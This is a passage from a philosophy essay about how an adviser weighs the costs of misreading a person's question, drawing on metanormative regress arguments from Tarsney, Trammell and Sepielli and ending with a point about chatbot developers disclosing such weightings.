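The 10 and the 4 depend on the standpoint used to set them. If Ana wrongly leaves because her adviser misread her question, much of the harm falls on her father. An impartial observer would count that harm in full. Someone who cared only about Ana's own good might rate that mistake at 2 and keep the other at 4, and the observer would then be the better choice only when *p* was above 4/6, or about 0.67. If *p* is 0.4, an adviser using the original numbers should ask Ana what she means, but one using the new numbers should treat her question as private without asking, because the expected loss from doing so is only 0.8. So the adviser can't use the calculation to choose between the two standpoints without first taking up one of them, or some third standpoint, to set the numbers.

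Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, discusses people who are unsure which moral theory is true. A natural suggestion is to weigh each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is correct. Tarsney notes that this seems to require a common scale for the strength of the reasons that rival theories recognise. Ana's adviser is in a slightly better position, because what she means is an ordinary matter of fact, although how much it matters if he misunderstands her is not.

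He could look for a further rule about whose prices to use, but he might doubt that rule too. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap?* imagines an adviser called Tim who answers doubts about one rule with another at the next level up, which may conflict with the one before. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds a similar regress in AI design. Robinson argues that existing proposals for where designers should stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and offers a new strategy.

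The regress would be vicious if the adviser had to finish it before answering Ana, but for many questions he doesn't have to start it. If *p* is 0.9, the observer is the better choice whether the first loss is 10 or 2, and if *p* is 0.05, the idealized self is. The dispute about losses affects only questions with intermediate values of *p*.

Even there, disagreement may shrink each time the adviser moves up a level. Tarsney describes a result of Philip Trammell's in which this happens when the rules compromise, meaning that each gives an option a score strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below. Something similar could happen with prices. Suppose two standpoints set the first price at 10 and 2, two rules for combining them give 8 and 4, and two rules for combining those give 7 and 5. The prices are approaching 6, which would put the threshold at 0.4. But Trammell's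 result also requires a finite number of rules at each level and a shared scale, and some popular rules don't compromise, such as following whichever theory seems most likely to be true. An adviser who takes that rule seriously may never settle on a price.

Andrew Sepielli, whom Tarsney quotes, points out that people often act without feeling any doubt. He can play a chord on the guitar without trying, even though he wouldn't bet his life on what the strings are, whereas on the banjo he has to try. A friend who has known Ana for years probably understands what she is asking in much the same way. Sepielli admits that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they are right to do so.

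Tarsney stops at a rule that applies to people whether or not they accept it. Tarsney argues that if every rule applied only to those who believed in it, someone with doubts at every level could never rationally choose anything, which would be absurd. Tarsney's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value across the theories one finds plausible. One could still ask what gives that rule its authority, much as Copp asked about Reason. Tarsney answers that the rule applies even to people who doubt it, and that some rule has to.

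The adviser can therefore answer Ana, but he will rely on a judgment about how bad each mistake would be, which he can't justify to everyone. Human advisers do this too, but Ana can allow for a priest's outlook. She can't do the same with a chatbot unless its developer tells her how it weighs one mistake against the other.
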